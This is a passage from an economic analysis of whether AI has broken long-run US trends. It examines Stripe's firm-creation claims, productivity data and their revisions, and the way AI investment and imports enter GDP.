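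A partial remedy is to weight each industry by its share of new firms nationally. Suppose software firms make up 40% of sign-ups on a platform but only 5% of new firms nationally. If software sign-ups double and all others grow 5%, the platform's total rises 43%. With national weights, the rise is just under 10%. Reweighting would remove the most obvious distortion, but it wouldn't correct for selection within an industry, because the software founders who choose Stripe may differ from those who don't.

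### Choosing the date and the series afterwards

The Collisons have pointed to three different times for the change: 2025, late 2025 to early 2026, and 1 January 2026. These may all describe one gradual acceleration. If so, the break would date to a period of several months, and 1 January would be just a convenient label within it.

Since Stripe chose the date after seeing the data, a test on the same data needs the higher critical values that apply when the break date is picked from the data. An analyst could instead treat the statement of 29 April as a forecast and test it only on data from the months since then, which Stripe could not have seen. Those months can show whether the rise lasted, but not that it began in January rather than March.

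Stripe also had many series to choose from besides firm creation, several of which were rising quickly. Stripe's *SaaS platforms are surging despite the SaaSpocalypse* reports that new platform businesses (companies whose software other businesses run on) were up 182% on a year earlier. At the conference, another executive, Will Gaybrick, showed that use of Stripe's command-line tool had "exploded" early in 2026. Gaybrick attributed this to AI agents, which seems right, but heavier use of a programming tool isn't a change in a long-run economic trend.

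Some of Stripe's series moved the other way. Carey (2026) reports in *Solo founding is at an all-time high* that median revenue in the first six months fell 23% for solo-founded Atlas startups in 2025, while revenue at the top decile rose 19%. The share of Atlas startups that raised money within three months of incorporating fell from 3.1% to 2.2%. This decline in fundraising could be bad news, or it could mean founders need less capital.

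The fall in solo founders' revenue is surprising, because the earlier Atlas review reported a 39% rise for the median of all its startups. Both results could be correct if companies with several founders did much better. Timing may also explain the difference, because a review written around the end of 2025 could cover six months of revenue only for companies founded by about the middle of the year, while the later post could include the rest. If so, solo founders who started in the second half of 2025 did much worse than those who started in the first. Patrick Collison wrote in *Atlas Year* that he was "not exactly sure how to explain" the simultaneous rise in the number of companies and their revenue.

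A company can avoid selective reporting by naming the series in advance and publishing all of them, including those that fall. For firm creation, a reasonable list would include new sign-ups, the share still taking payments after a year, and median revenue. A lasting rise in all three would be much more persuasive than a surge in sign-ups alone.

### Stripe's interest in the conclusion

Stripe benefits if investors believe that an AI-driven transition has begun. It sells payment tools to AI companies, and in the letter it announced its purchase of OpenRouter, a startup that routes requests between AI models. Axios reported that Stripe paid more than $8 billion, mostly in stock. A company paying in stock can give up fewer shares when investors value them highly. Stripe also argues in the letter that staying private is a "growing advantage" in the singularity.

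The claim could still be true. Stripe's willingness to make its largest acquisition suggests that its executives believe it, but they could be sincere and still mistake their company's success for a change in the economy. If Stripe were a public company, investors might have pressed them on this, and FT Alphaville notes that its chief executive might have had to explain what "the singularity" meant.

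An obvious remedy is to let people with no stake in the answer analyze the data. Kharazian (2026) mentions in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that data from Ramp, a corporate card company, are now available in FRED. If Stripe's data were there too, outsiders could fit their own baselines, although selection effects would remain.

### Private data as an early signal

The strongest reply to these objections is that waiting for official data could mean missing the start of a real change. Official counts of new employers lag by years, as Apricitas' *America's New Business Boom* (2024) also points out, but Stripe sees a new business's first payment on the day it happens. A customer's payment is also better evidence of a working business than a request for a tax number, and Stripe can see sole owners who never request one.

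Stripe's figures are available sooner than official data on revenue and survival, but this advantage is much smaller for the number of people trying to start a business, because the Census Bureau publishes its application counts within about two weeks. If the surge on Stripe was an early sign of a national one, applications should have followed it within a few months. They were above their first-quarter average in the spring and in July, but slightly below it by October.

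Stripe had a record month for Atlas incorporations in March, and Marginal Revolution notes that state filings collected by Registered Agents Inc. also set a monthly record, which gives some independent support for a rise. But from February to September, those filings were only about 18% higher than a year earlier. Stripe was probably right that more people were starting businesses, but its own growth greatly overstates the increase.

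Stripe could test how useful its data are as an early signal by going back to 2019. An analyst would forecast business applications, or later counts of real firms, from their own past values, then add Stripe's sign-ups from earlier months and see whether the forecast errors shrink. The test should use months not used to fit the forecast. It should also give results with and without 2020, because that year's enormous surge could otherwise determine the result.

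### What Stripe would need to release

Stripe already has the most important piece, the monthly series behind its April chart. It could publish the series as an index, with January 2019 set to 100, and keep the actual counts secret. To make the claim testable, the release would need:

1. A fixed definition of a new business, such as one that takes its first payment from a customer. The rules should cover duplicate accounts, fraud and merchants that arrive through another company's platform.
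2. Separate figures by country and industry, and for firms less than a year old.
3. The results of the monthly sample of newly registered firms, to measure Stripe's share.
4. A list of product changes that could affect the numbers. Since January 2025, for example, Atlas has let founders take payments before they have a tax number, and Carey says this explains part of the faster time to first revenue.
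5. Every data vintage, so that outsiders can see what later revisions changed.
6. A baseline, a window and a test, all published before the new data arrive.

Because Collison said that some metrics began to inflect in late 2025, the baseline window should end by about September 2025. Starting it in January 2021 would leave out the first pandemic jump and give 57 months of data. Stripe could then predict, for instance, that the number of new US firms joining, adjusted for changes in Stripe's market share, will stay at least 20% above the old trend in every quarter of 2027. If the adjusted number fell below that line in any quarter, the forecast would have failed, however many customers Stripe had gained.

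## Has productivity growth broken from its trend?

US labor productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the 2010s, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. The faster growth seems to have begun before ChatGPT came out. The figures for 2026 are strong evidence against an explosion in growth that started in January, but they can't show whether trend growth rose by one percentage point or not at all. It will probably take years to find that out.

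### What the two measures count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates labor productivity by dividing an index of real output, which comes from the GDP accounts, by an index of hours worked, which comes mainly from surveys. Its main series covers the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of GDP. The sector leaves out government, private households and most non-profits because their output is estimated mainly from their inputs.

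The Bureau reports each quarter's growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter repeated itself four times:

$$\text{annual rate} = \left(\frac{X_t}{X_{t-1}}\right)^{4} - 1$$

High productivity growth doesn't necessarily mean that anyone found a better way to work. An article by the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the second quarter of 2020 as an example. Output per hour rose 4.1% that quarter, an annual rate of 17.3%, because hours fell faster than output. Hours fell at an annual rate of 44.6%, and output at 35.0%.

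Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to get closer to that. It removes the part of growth that comes from giving workers more equipment and software, and the part that comes from a more skilled or experienced workforce. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, goes one step further and removes changes in how hard firms use the workers and machines they already have. In growth rates, the full breakdown is

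$$g_{Y/H} = \alpha\, g_{K/H} + (1-\alpha)\, g_Q + g_U + g_A$$

where $Y/H$ is output per hour, $K/H$ is capital per hour, $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, $Q$ is the quality of labor, $U$ is utilization and $A$ is technology. Ordinary TFP growth is $g_U + g_A$. Utilization-adjusted TFP growth is $g_A$ alone.

The adjustment matters because capital statistics count machines, not the hours they run. Suppose a factory adds a second shift, doubling both its hours of labor and its output with the same machines. If capital's share is 40%, ordinary TFP rises by 32%, although the factory's technology hasn't changed. Labor effort causes a similar problem. If a firm keeps idle staff through a slump, its measured productivity falls, then rises when orders return.

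San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these annual rates for the business sector, as of August:

| Growth (%) | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Four-quarter average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor productivity | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Utilization | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| TFP, adjusted for utilization | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

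Taken literally, the last row would mean that American technology got worse at a rate of about 2% a year in the first half of 2026. That is hard to believe of any half-year, and especially this one. Nobody observes effort directly, so the adjustment has to infer it from other data, and any error in that estimate enters the technology figure with the opposite sign. The adjusted series is useful over several years, but a couple of negative quarters are weak evidence about technology.

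### One quarter, two vintages

In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. On 8 December it raised the estimate to 4.9%, the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020 (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Almost all of this revision came from output growth, which the BLS raised by 1.2 points. The government had already raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (Mutikani, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). The BLS also raised its estimate of productivity growth over the year from 2.1% (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) to 2.4%.

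Revisions can also lower an estimate. Used Car News, a trade publication, reported a first estimate of 2.8% for the fourth quarter of 2025 in *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and the next estimate, 1.8%, in *Productivity Increased in Q4*. By August 2026 the figure was 1.6%, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The same August data showed 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025. If 4.9% is now the highest rate since 2020, the Bureau must have lowered the 5.2% figure too.

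These changes are fairly normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects its second revision to land between 1.0 points below and 1.3 points above the first estimate about 80% of the time. Later revisions are larger. In *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) compared first estimates for 2000–2015 with the figures five years later and found that they differed by an average of 1.64 points, up or down. Changes made after the second revision had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Based on that record, a quarterly growth estimate of 4.9% after the second revision could plausibly end up anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

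A single quarter affects a longer average much less. The December revision of 1.3 points raised growth over the year by 0.3 points, but raised average growth since late 2019 by only about 0.05 points, because that average covers 27 quarters.

This protection fails when the government revises many quarters in the same direction, as it did in September 2024. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) uses James Kahn and Robert Rich's model to estimate the chance that productivity is in a fast-growth period. With data from August 2024, the model still indicated slow growth. The September revision raised average growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, and raised the model's other inputs by more. With November data, the model put the chance of fast growth at 41% and dated the possible shift to early 2023. Most of the evidence for that shift came from revised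 estimates of quarters that had ended long before.

Anyone testing for a break should save the data they used and rerun the test on later vintages, because a result that depends on one release is weak evidence.

### How the comparison period decides the verdict

From the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew 2.3% a year. The table compares this with growth in other periods. The averages for 2007–2019 and since 1947 are from the BLS, and the others are from the Cleveland Fed.

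| Comparison period | Growth per year | Productivity in Q3 2026, relative to that pace since late 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last business cycle, 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 5.4% higher |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% | 0.7% higher |
| 1973–1996 | 1.5% | 5.4% higher |
| 1947–1972, and the ten years after 1996 | 2.9% | 3.9% lower |

Recent productivity growth is clearly faster than in the last business cycle, but it is ordinary compared with the whole postwar record. The Stanford tracker's neutral rating for labor productivity is closer to what the longer comparison shows.

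But "ordinary" is a bit misleading here. For most of the postwar period, productivity has grown at either about 3% or about 1.5% a year, so the 2.2% average is a mixture of the two rather than a normal pace. Growth of 2.3% is about midway between the two rates, which makes it unusually hard to classify.

The measured acceleration also depends on the starting date. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compares 1.3% growth in 2013–2019 with 2.4% since 2022, an acceleration of 1.1 points instead of 0.8. In data available a year later, productivity fell at annual rates of 6.0% and then 3.7% in the first two quarters of 2022. A comparison that begins right after that fall includes any rebound. Syverson thinks the pandemic swings were mostly spurious, caused by changes in who was working and how hard. If so, starting from late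 2019 is safer, because the upswing and downswing largely cancel out.

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) estimates that business-sector productivity grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. Combined with the BLS average since 2019, this implies growth of roughly 1.9% a year between late 2019 and early 2023. The 1.9% figure is rough because the two series cover slightly different sectors, but it suggests that productivity was already growing somewhat faster than in the last business cycle before generative AI could have had much effect.

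### How long a break takes to show up

In the BLS data, quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 2.0 points from 2013 to 2019, and 3.6 points if the sample continues to mid-2023 and includes the pandemic. The average of $n$ independent quarters has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a rise of $\delta$ points in trend growth will typically stand two standard errors clear after

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

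quarters. Rounding up to whole quarters gives the following waits.

| Lasting rise in growth | With the noise of 2013–2019 | With the pandemic's noise included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 64 quarters | 208 quarters |
| 1 point | 16 quarters | 52 quarters |
| 2 points | 4 quarters | 13 quarters |
| 5 points | 1 quarter | 3 quarters |

Detecting a change in productivity growth takes four times as long if the change is half as large. A burst of growth on the scale some AI executives describe would be obvious within a year, but the one-percentage-point rise that many economists think plausible might not be detectable until the 2030s.

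In the one-point case, the formula's wait gives only even odds of detection, and raising the odds to 80% doubles it. The formula also treats the old growth rate as known, but that rate is estimated by averaging the 48 quarters of the last cycle, which lengthens the wait further. However, productivity growth had an autocorrelation of about −0.3 from 2013 to 2019, so a high quarter was usually followed by a lower one. This made averages more reliable than the formula assumes, which shortens the wait. With all three adjustments and the lower noise level, the wait is about 26 quarters, or six and a half years.

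By the same method, the 0.8-point acceleration since late 2019 is 2.3 standard errors from zero if we assume the quieter noise level and 1.3 if we assume the pandemic's. This is borderline evidence of a break, and the acceleration began six years before Stripe's date.

The same arithmetic can test for a break in January 2026. Growth in the three quarters since then was 0.8% (as of August), 2.1% and 4.9%, an average of 2.6%. If trend growth had jumped by five points on 1 January, from 2.3% to 7.3%, that average would be about four standard errors below the new trend using the lower noise estimate, and more than two using the pandemic estimate. Revisions are unlikely to close the gap, since they would have to raise average growth across the three quarters by nearly five points. Given the noise, the data are consistent with both a one-point rise in the trend, to 3.3%, and no rise at all.

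Productivity growth averaged about 1.5% in the first half of 2026, which was slower than in 2025 and the same as the average pace of the 2010s. The case for any acceleration in 2026 depends on the summer quarter alone, and the Bureau will revise that quarter's figure again on 4 February 2027.

### How economists recognized the last two breaks

Kahn and Rich's model assumes that productivity always has one of two trend growth rates, which it estimates at 1.3% and 3.0%. Each quarter, there is some chance that the trend switches from one rate to the other. The model also uses real wages and consumption per hour worked. These tend to follow productivity in the long run, so if all three speed up together, the change is more likely to last.

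With hindsight, the model dates a slowdown to 1973, an acceleration to 1997 and another slowdown to 2005. Hansen's 2001 article, which used a different method and looked only at durable goods manufacturing, found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996. The dates needn't conflict, because productivity could well have sped up in computer manufacturing before it did in the whole economy.

This model recognized the faster growth of the 1990s sooner than one might expect. With only the data available at the time, its estimated chance of fast growth had clearly risen by August 1998, and by August 1999 it nearly matched the estimate made with full hindsight. The model also took about two years to detect the 2005 slowdown. This fits the formula above, which gives about seven quarters for a change of 1.5 points.

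Human forecasters were slower, and the Congressional Budget Office did not catch up until 2000. Under Edge and colleagues' updating rule, a forecaster would have needed nearly six years after the 1973 slowdown to move halfway from 2.9% to 1.5%. The Cleveland Fed notes that many economists blame this delay for part of the inflation of the 1970s, because policymakers thought the economy could grow faster than it could.

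Faster detection brings more false alarms. The Cleveland Fed reports that the model several times showed early signs of a change that did not occur, mostly around recessions. The results for the mid-1980s and early 1990s were also ambiguous, and still are.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a similar model. With data through the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance of a fast-growth period based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on TFP adjusted for utilization. The letter also reruns the model as if it were 1997. Both probabilities were rising then, and labor productivity gave the more hopeful signal, but neither was conclusive. The letter cites this resemblance as a reason for cautious optimism.

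That seems fair, but if a change as large as the one in 1997 had happened in early 2023, a model of this kind should probably have given it a high probability by the end of 2025. A chance of 57% suggests that the change was smaller, or that noise from the pandemic is still distorting the estimates. It could also mean that growth has settled between the two rates the model allows. A model with only two growth rates is poorly suited to detecting a third, and it also couldn't distinguish a repeat of the 1990s from something much larger.

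### What the official figures could miss

The best-known reason to distrust weak productivity data is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed. New general-purpose technologies raise productivity only after firms train people and reorganize their work. This training and reorganization is investment, but the national accounts mostly record it as an ordinary cost.

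Official statistics can understate productivity growth when firms first reorganize around AI and overstate it later. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its processes around AI. Sales fall 5% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls 5%. If the new processes are worth what they cost, true output hasn't fallen. Later the five return to their old jobs, and the new processes lift sales 5% above the original level. Measured TFP is then also 5% above its original level, but some of that gain is the return on an investment that the accounts never recorded.

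Syverson reports that for earlier technologies the first phase could last well over a decade, with a total error of 10% or more. So slow growth in official productivity figures doesn't prove that AI is having no effect.

Other benefits might never show up in the statistics. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the transformation may barely register there, according to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026). GDP counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that answers a medical question adds nothing to it directly. Fortune (2026), quoting the economist Serdar Ozkan, argues that when AI makes something abundant, such as marketing copy, it also makes it less valuable, and the gain disappears from the data.

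Ozkan's point needs qualifying, because real output already adjusts for falling prices. If a company used to buy ten illustrations for $100 and now buys twenty for the same money, real output doubles, provided the price index records that each one costs half as much. The gain disappears if the index misses the price cut, for example by treating AI illustrations as a different product. Even with perfect measurement, a product that becomes very cheap usually ends up as a small part of total spending, so improving it further adds little to growth. Most of what people spend money on has not become cheaper, so this small contribution is correct.

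The main reply to all of these arguments is that the accounts understate productivity growth only while the share of output they miss is rising. If they miss 2% every year, measured growth is still correct. The Cleveland Fed similarly argues that a constant bias wouldn't necessarily change when a model detects a shift. It notes that Kahn and Rich's model detected the shift in the 1990s, when economists had similar worries about measurement, but could have missed a later acceleration if the bias has grown since 2005.

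Mismeasurement could hide a moderate effect of AI, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of explosive growth. The nonfarm business sector produces roughly $22 trillion a year. Hiding one point of extra growth would require uncounted output to rise by about $220 billion each year, which is possible if many firms are reorganizing at once. Hiding five points would require it to rise by $1.1 trillion in the first year and by more in each year after that. Even the errors that Syverson describes, if they came to 10% over ten years, would average only about one point a year.

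The Bureau's productivity figures alone also can't test the J-curve hypothesis, because slow growth fits its initial investment phase and fast growth fits the second phase. To make it testable, its supporters would need to estimate the uncounted investment separately, for instance from spending on training and reorganization, and say in advance when the second phase should begin. The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with crediting AI for the acceleration since 2022. If firms are still in the investment phase, AI should be lowering measured growth, so something else must have raised it.

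### How economists read the figures in 2026

Li's breakdown shows where the extra growth came from. The last column combines capital per worker, utilization and the skills of the workforce.

| Business sector | Labor productivity | Adjusted TFP | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

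Labor productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, but adjusted TFP accounted for only 0.2 points of the increase. In the 1990s boom, TFP accounted for most of it. So far, workers have more equipment and firms are using their resources more intensively, but there is little sign that the economy as a whole has become better at turning inputs into output.

Optimists think faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP) will follow. The San Francisco Fed notes that labor productivity also grew faster than TFP from about mid-1996, before the full benefits of computers appeared in the data. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* calls the 2.5% trend it measured early in the year the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. Brynjolfsson went further in February, in an op-ed titled "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible", as Fortune (2026) reported. But the same article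 quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who sees AI "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

The Harvard economist Jason Furman is somewhere in between. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that he expects labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. At the average growth he reports, 2.1% a year, productivity ended up nearly 4% above where growth of 1.5% would have left it, so AI would account for about an eighth of the excess. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that there had been no AI miracle and that TFP growth in 2026 was negative. The TFP claim relies on short-run figures, which are the least reliable.

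Several explanations for rising productivity have nothing to do with AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* mentions tighter immigration policy, which removes workers from less productive sectors such as farming. If the workers who leave supplied 1% of all hours and produced half the average per hour, national productivity rises about 0.5% without anyone becoming more productive. An economist quoted in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) credits investment in equipment and research, and people staying in their jobs longer and getting better at them.

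Luck gives the most developed skeptical account in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, arguing that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have been correcting this since. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in labor input has slowed by about 1.3 points a year, while output has grown at nearly its old pace. In 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year. Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, found that the pattern Luck describes has been common since the mid-1980s, with labor productivity tending to rise when hours are weak.

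BLS data show hours growing 0.4% a year since late 2019 and 0.2% over the latest year, so Luck overstates in saying that they are falling. But the main contrast with the 1990s still holds. Even with a strong summer, output grew 2.6% over the year to the third quarter, slightly below its average for this cycle.

If Luck is right, the pickup is a level shift that will end once firms have shed their surplus workers. The longer the fast growth lasts, the less plausible this explanation becomes, because the initial surplus must have been larger. If productivity has grown 2.4% a year instead of 1.3% since the end of 2022, the surplus would have had to be about 4% of all hours to explain the growth through the third quarter of 2026. That is large but conceivable after the hiring of 2021. If the growth continued through the end of 2028, the surplus would have had to be nearly 7%.

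## What does the rise in AI investment show?

US investment in computing has clearly broken from its earlier trend, almost certainly because of AI. But the break began in 2023, and much of the money pays for hardware made abroad. The spending shows only that companies expect AI to be very valuable, and investors once had similar hopes for railroads and fiber-optic cable.

### How much companies are spending

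The national accounts don't report AI investment separately, so analysts have to infer it from broader categories. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022.

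The research group Epoch AI, which published the estimate, extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP and attributes everything above it to AI. It then adds data center construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. The trend period rightly ends just before the boom. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that such estimates get less reliable as other trends affect the series. For example, companies may be cutting ordinary IT budgets to pay for AI, in which case the true figure is above 0.8%. The estimate also leaves out software.

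The share has probably risen since. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) then revised total investment upward.

Higher prices account for part of any recent rise in investment's share of GDP. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades. A share of GDP measured in current dollars can therefore rise even if companies install no more computers than before.

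The figure from company accounts is much larger. In February, Fortune (2026) cited a forecast by the investment firm Apollo that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, would invest about $646 billion in 2026, or 2% of US GDP. In 2022, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested a total of $155 billion. These totals include data centers in other countries and spending unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, according to Soto and colleagues. But the totals can omit data centers that the companies lease.

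### Why much of the spending doesn't add to GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, and the usual way to add it up is

$$GDP = C + I + G + X - M$$

where $C$ is consumer spending, $I$ is investment, $G$ is government purchases, $X$ is exports and $M$ is imports. Imports have a minus sign because the other terms already include them. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan and pays American builders $30 million for a building to put them in. Investment rises by $130 million, imports rise by $100 million, and GDP rises by $30 million. The imported servers don't lower GDP. Subtracting them only cancels an entry for something that Americans bought but didn't make.

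Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve economists' results for two quarters. The table's gross figure for early 2026 is the sum of the other two.

| Contribution to GDP growth (percentage points, annual rate) | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related investment, gross | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| AI-related investment, net | 0.14 | 0.73 |

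Imports canceled about four-fifths of the gross contribution in the first of these quarters and less than two-fifths in the second. As a result, AI's net contribution rose fivefold, while its gross contribution rose by a little over half. The net increase mostly reflects when the hardware arrived and how much arrived, so it is little evidence of any change in what AI does for the economy.

The net figures are still rough. Some imported computers go to households, so Soto and colleagues count only part of the import drag. They scale it by

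$$w = \frac{\text{capital goods imports}}{\text{capital goods imports} + \text{consumer goods imports}}$$

If the US imported $90 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, they would count 60% of computer imports. That share is probably too low during a data center boom, when businesses buy an unusually large share of imported computers. If so, even the net contributions are too high. Their measure of investment also includes software and power facilities unrelated to AI, but leaves out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centers.

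In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software in the third quarter of 2026 was about equal to imports of computers, parts and semiconductors, so the two nearly cancel out in GDP. This comparison may understate AI's contribution because it leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic. It may also miss imported chips that were still in warehouses. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that inventories grew strongly that quarter. If some of that growth was imported chips, they were offset in inventories rather than in computer investment.

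AI-related products rose from 15% of all US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to research that Axios cites. Imports will probably stay high as long as the AI buildout continues. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) point out in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that companies have to keep buying each new generation of equipment to benefit from its improvements.

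### Why estimates of AI's share of growth disagree

Many economists express AI's contribution as a share of GDP growth. Gizmodo reported three very different figures for 2025. James Knightley of the bank ING calculated two figures for the year to mid-2026. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* covers the latest three quarters.

| Estimate | Period | Share of GDP growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
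| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half of 2025 | 92% |
| St. Louis Fed economists | Q3 2025 | 39% |
| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically zero" |
| Knightley, computers and software only | Year to Q2 2026 | 44% |
| Knightley, broad measure | Year to Q2 2026 | 50% |
| Apollo | Latest three quarters | 65% |

Both of Knightley's figures are before subtracting imports, and Apollo's probably is too. Apollo's figure is equivalent to about 1.7 points of growth a year, well above even the Federal Reserve economists' gross figure for early 2026.

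The shares also depend heavily on total growth, which can be close to zero. On current figures, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Gross AI investment would account for nearly 400% of growth in that quarter but only 56% in the next, even though it contributed more percentage points. It is safer to measure the contribution in percentage points, and over a full year rather than a quarter.

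None of these calculations estimates how much the economy would have grown without AI. Baker argues that the boom is taking construction workers and other resources from other projects. Investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and real spending on other types of equipment has barely risen in two years. If AI projects displaced some of this investment, AI's true effect on growth is smaller than the accounts show. But Baker also thinks that rising share prices, driven largely by AI, have led richer households to spend more, which would make the true effect larger.

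### What spending can indicate

Investment is easier to attribute to AI than firm creation or productivity is, because companies say what they are buying and AI servers have few other uses. A break in investment that starts in 2023 is therefore convincing evidence that AI has influenced what companies buy.

The rise in AI investment is much weaker evidence of a transition in the economy. Spending on a data center counts as investment during construction, whether or not anyone later pays to use it. A few companies also make most of the spending decisions. If each one builds mainly because its rivals do, their budgets are closer to a single forecast than to several independent ones.

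A rough calculation shows how much the boom should change an undecided observer's estimate. Suppose a transition has a 10% chance of arriving soon. If it is coming, a boom this large has a 90% chance of happening first, because AI needs the computing capacity. If it isn't coming, there might still be a 40% chance of such a boom, since investors are often too optimistic. Seeing the boom should then raise the observer's estimate from 10% to 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but the result depends mainly on how often similar booms happen without a transition, and such booms don't seem to have been rare in the past.

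Soto and colleagues similarly describe the evidence up to July 2026 as consistent with a "buildout phase", with few signs yet of a broad effect on employment or productivity.

### A break in the wrong decade

Even a formal test on investment data can give a misleading date. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle*, an exploratory paper by Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma (2026), studied whether US investment in information technology still rises and falls with GDP. It compared 2009–2019 with an "AI Era", defined as beginning in 2021. The correlation between investment growth and GDP growth fell from +0.33 to −0.25, with a p-value of 0.041.

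This was one of four such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.164, so the apparent break caused by AI is not statistically significant at the 5% level. A search for the best break date found the third quarter of 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. The correlation was +0.45 before that date and −0.12 after it. The test statistic was 9.69, above the 5% critical value of 8.85 used in the test.

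There is also reason for caution about the 2014 date. Such searches skip the ends of the sample, so this one couldn't have found a break after about mid-2021, including at ChatGPT's release or the start of the investment boom. The years after 2014 also include the pandemic, when GDP fell sharply and recovered within months. A few extreme quarters could account for much of the change in the correlation.

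More fundamentally, this tests whether investment and GDP move together. If computer investment grew by exactly 40% every year, its growth would have zero correlation with GDP growth, however large the investment became. An analyst who wants to date the start of the AI boom should test the level or growth of investment itself.

### Railroads and telecoms

How AI compares with earlier booms depends on whether we measure total investment or the rise since each boom began. A chart by the asset manager Vanguard shows that AI investment had risen by about 1.1 percentage points three to four years into the boom. The rise in railroad investment peaked at around 1.3 points after about five years, and the rise in telecommunications investment peaked at 1.2 points after five or six. By this measure, AI investment has come close to the earlier peaks in less time.

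Tunguz (2025), a venture investor, puts peak railroad investment at 6% of GDP, several times the share the US now spends on AI. This can be consistent with Vanguard's smaller number if railroad investment was already high when the boom began. The two figures may also refer to different railroad booms.

The largest figures for AI are mostly forecasts. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes a Brookings paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School. In the paper's central case, spending totals $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year, which is more than in two earlier infrastructure booms. Zitron (2026), in *How Has AI Changed The Economy?*, objects that six of the eight years are estimates, which is a good reason not to compare this average with booms that have finished.

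Railroads and telecommunications both mattered a great deal, but their investors often did badly. American railroad companies built 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1871, often in remote areas. A financial panic followed in 1873, then a long depression, but the rail network still more than doubled by 1890. In telecommunications, annual investment by listed companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or from about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. By 2002 the industry had crashed, and only 2.7% of fiber-optic lines were in use.

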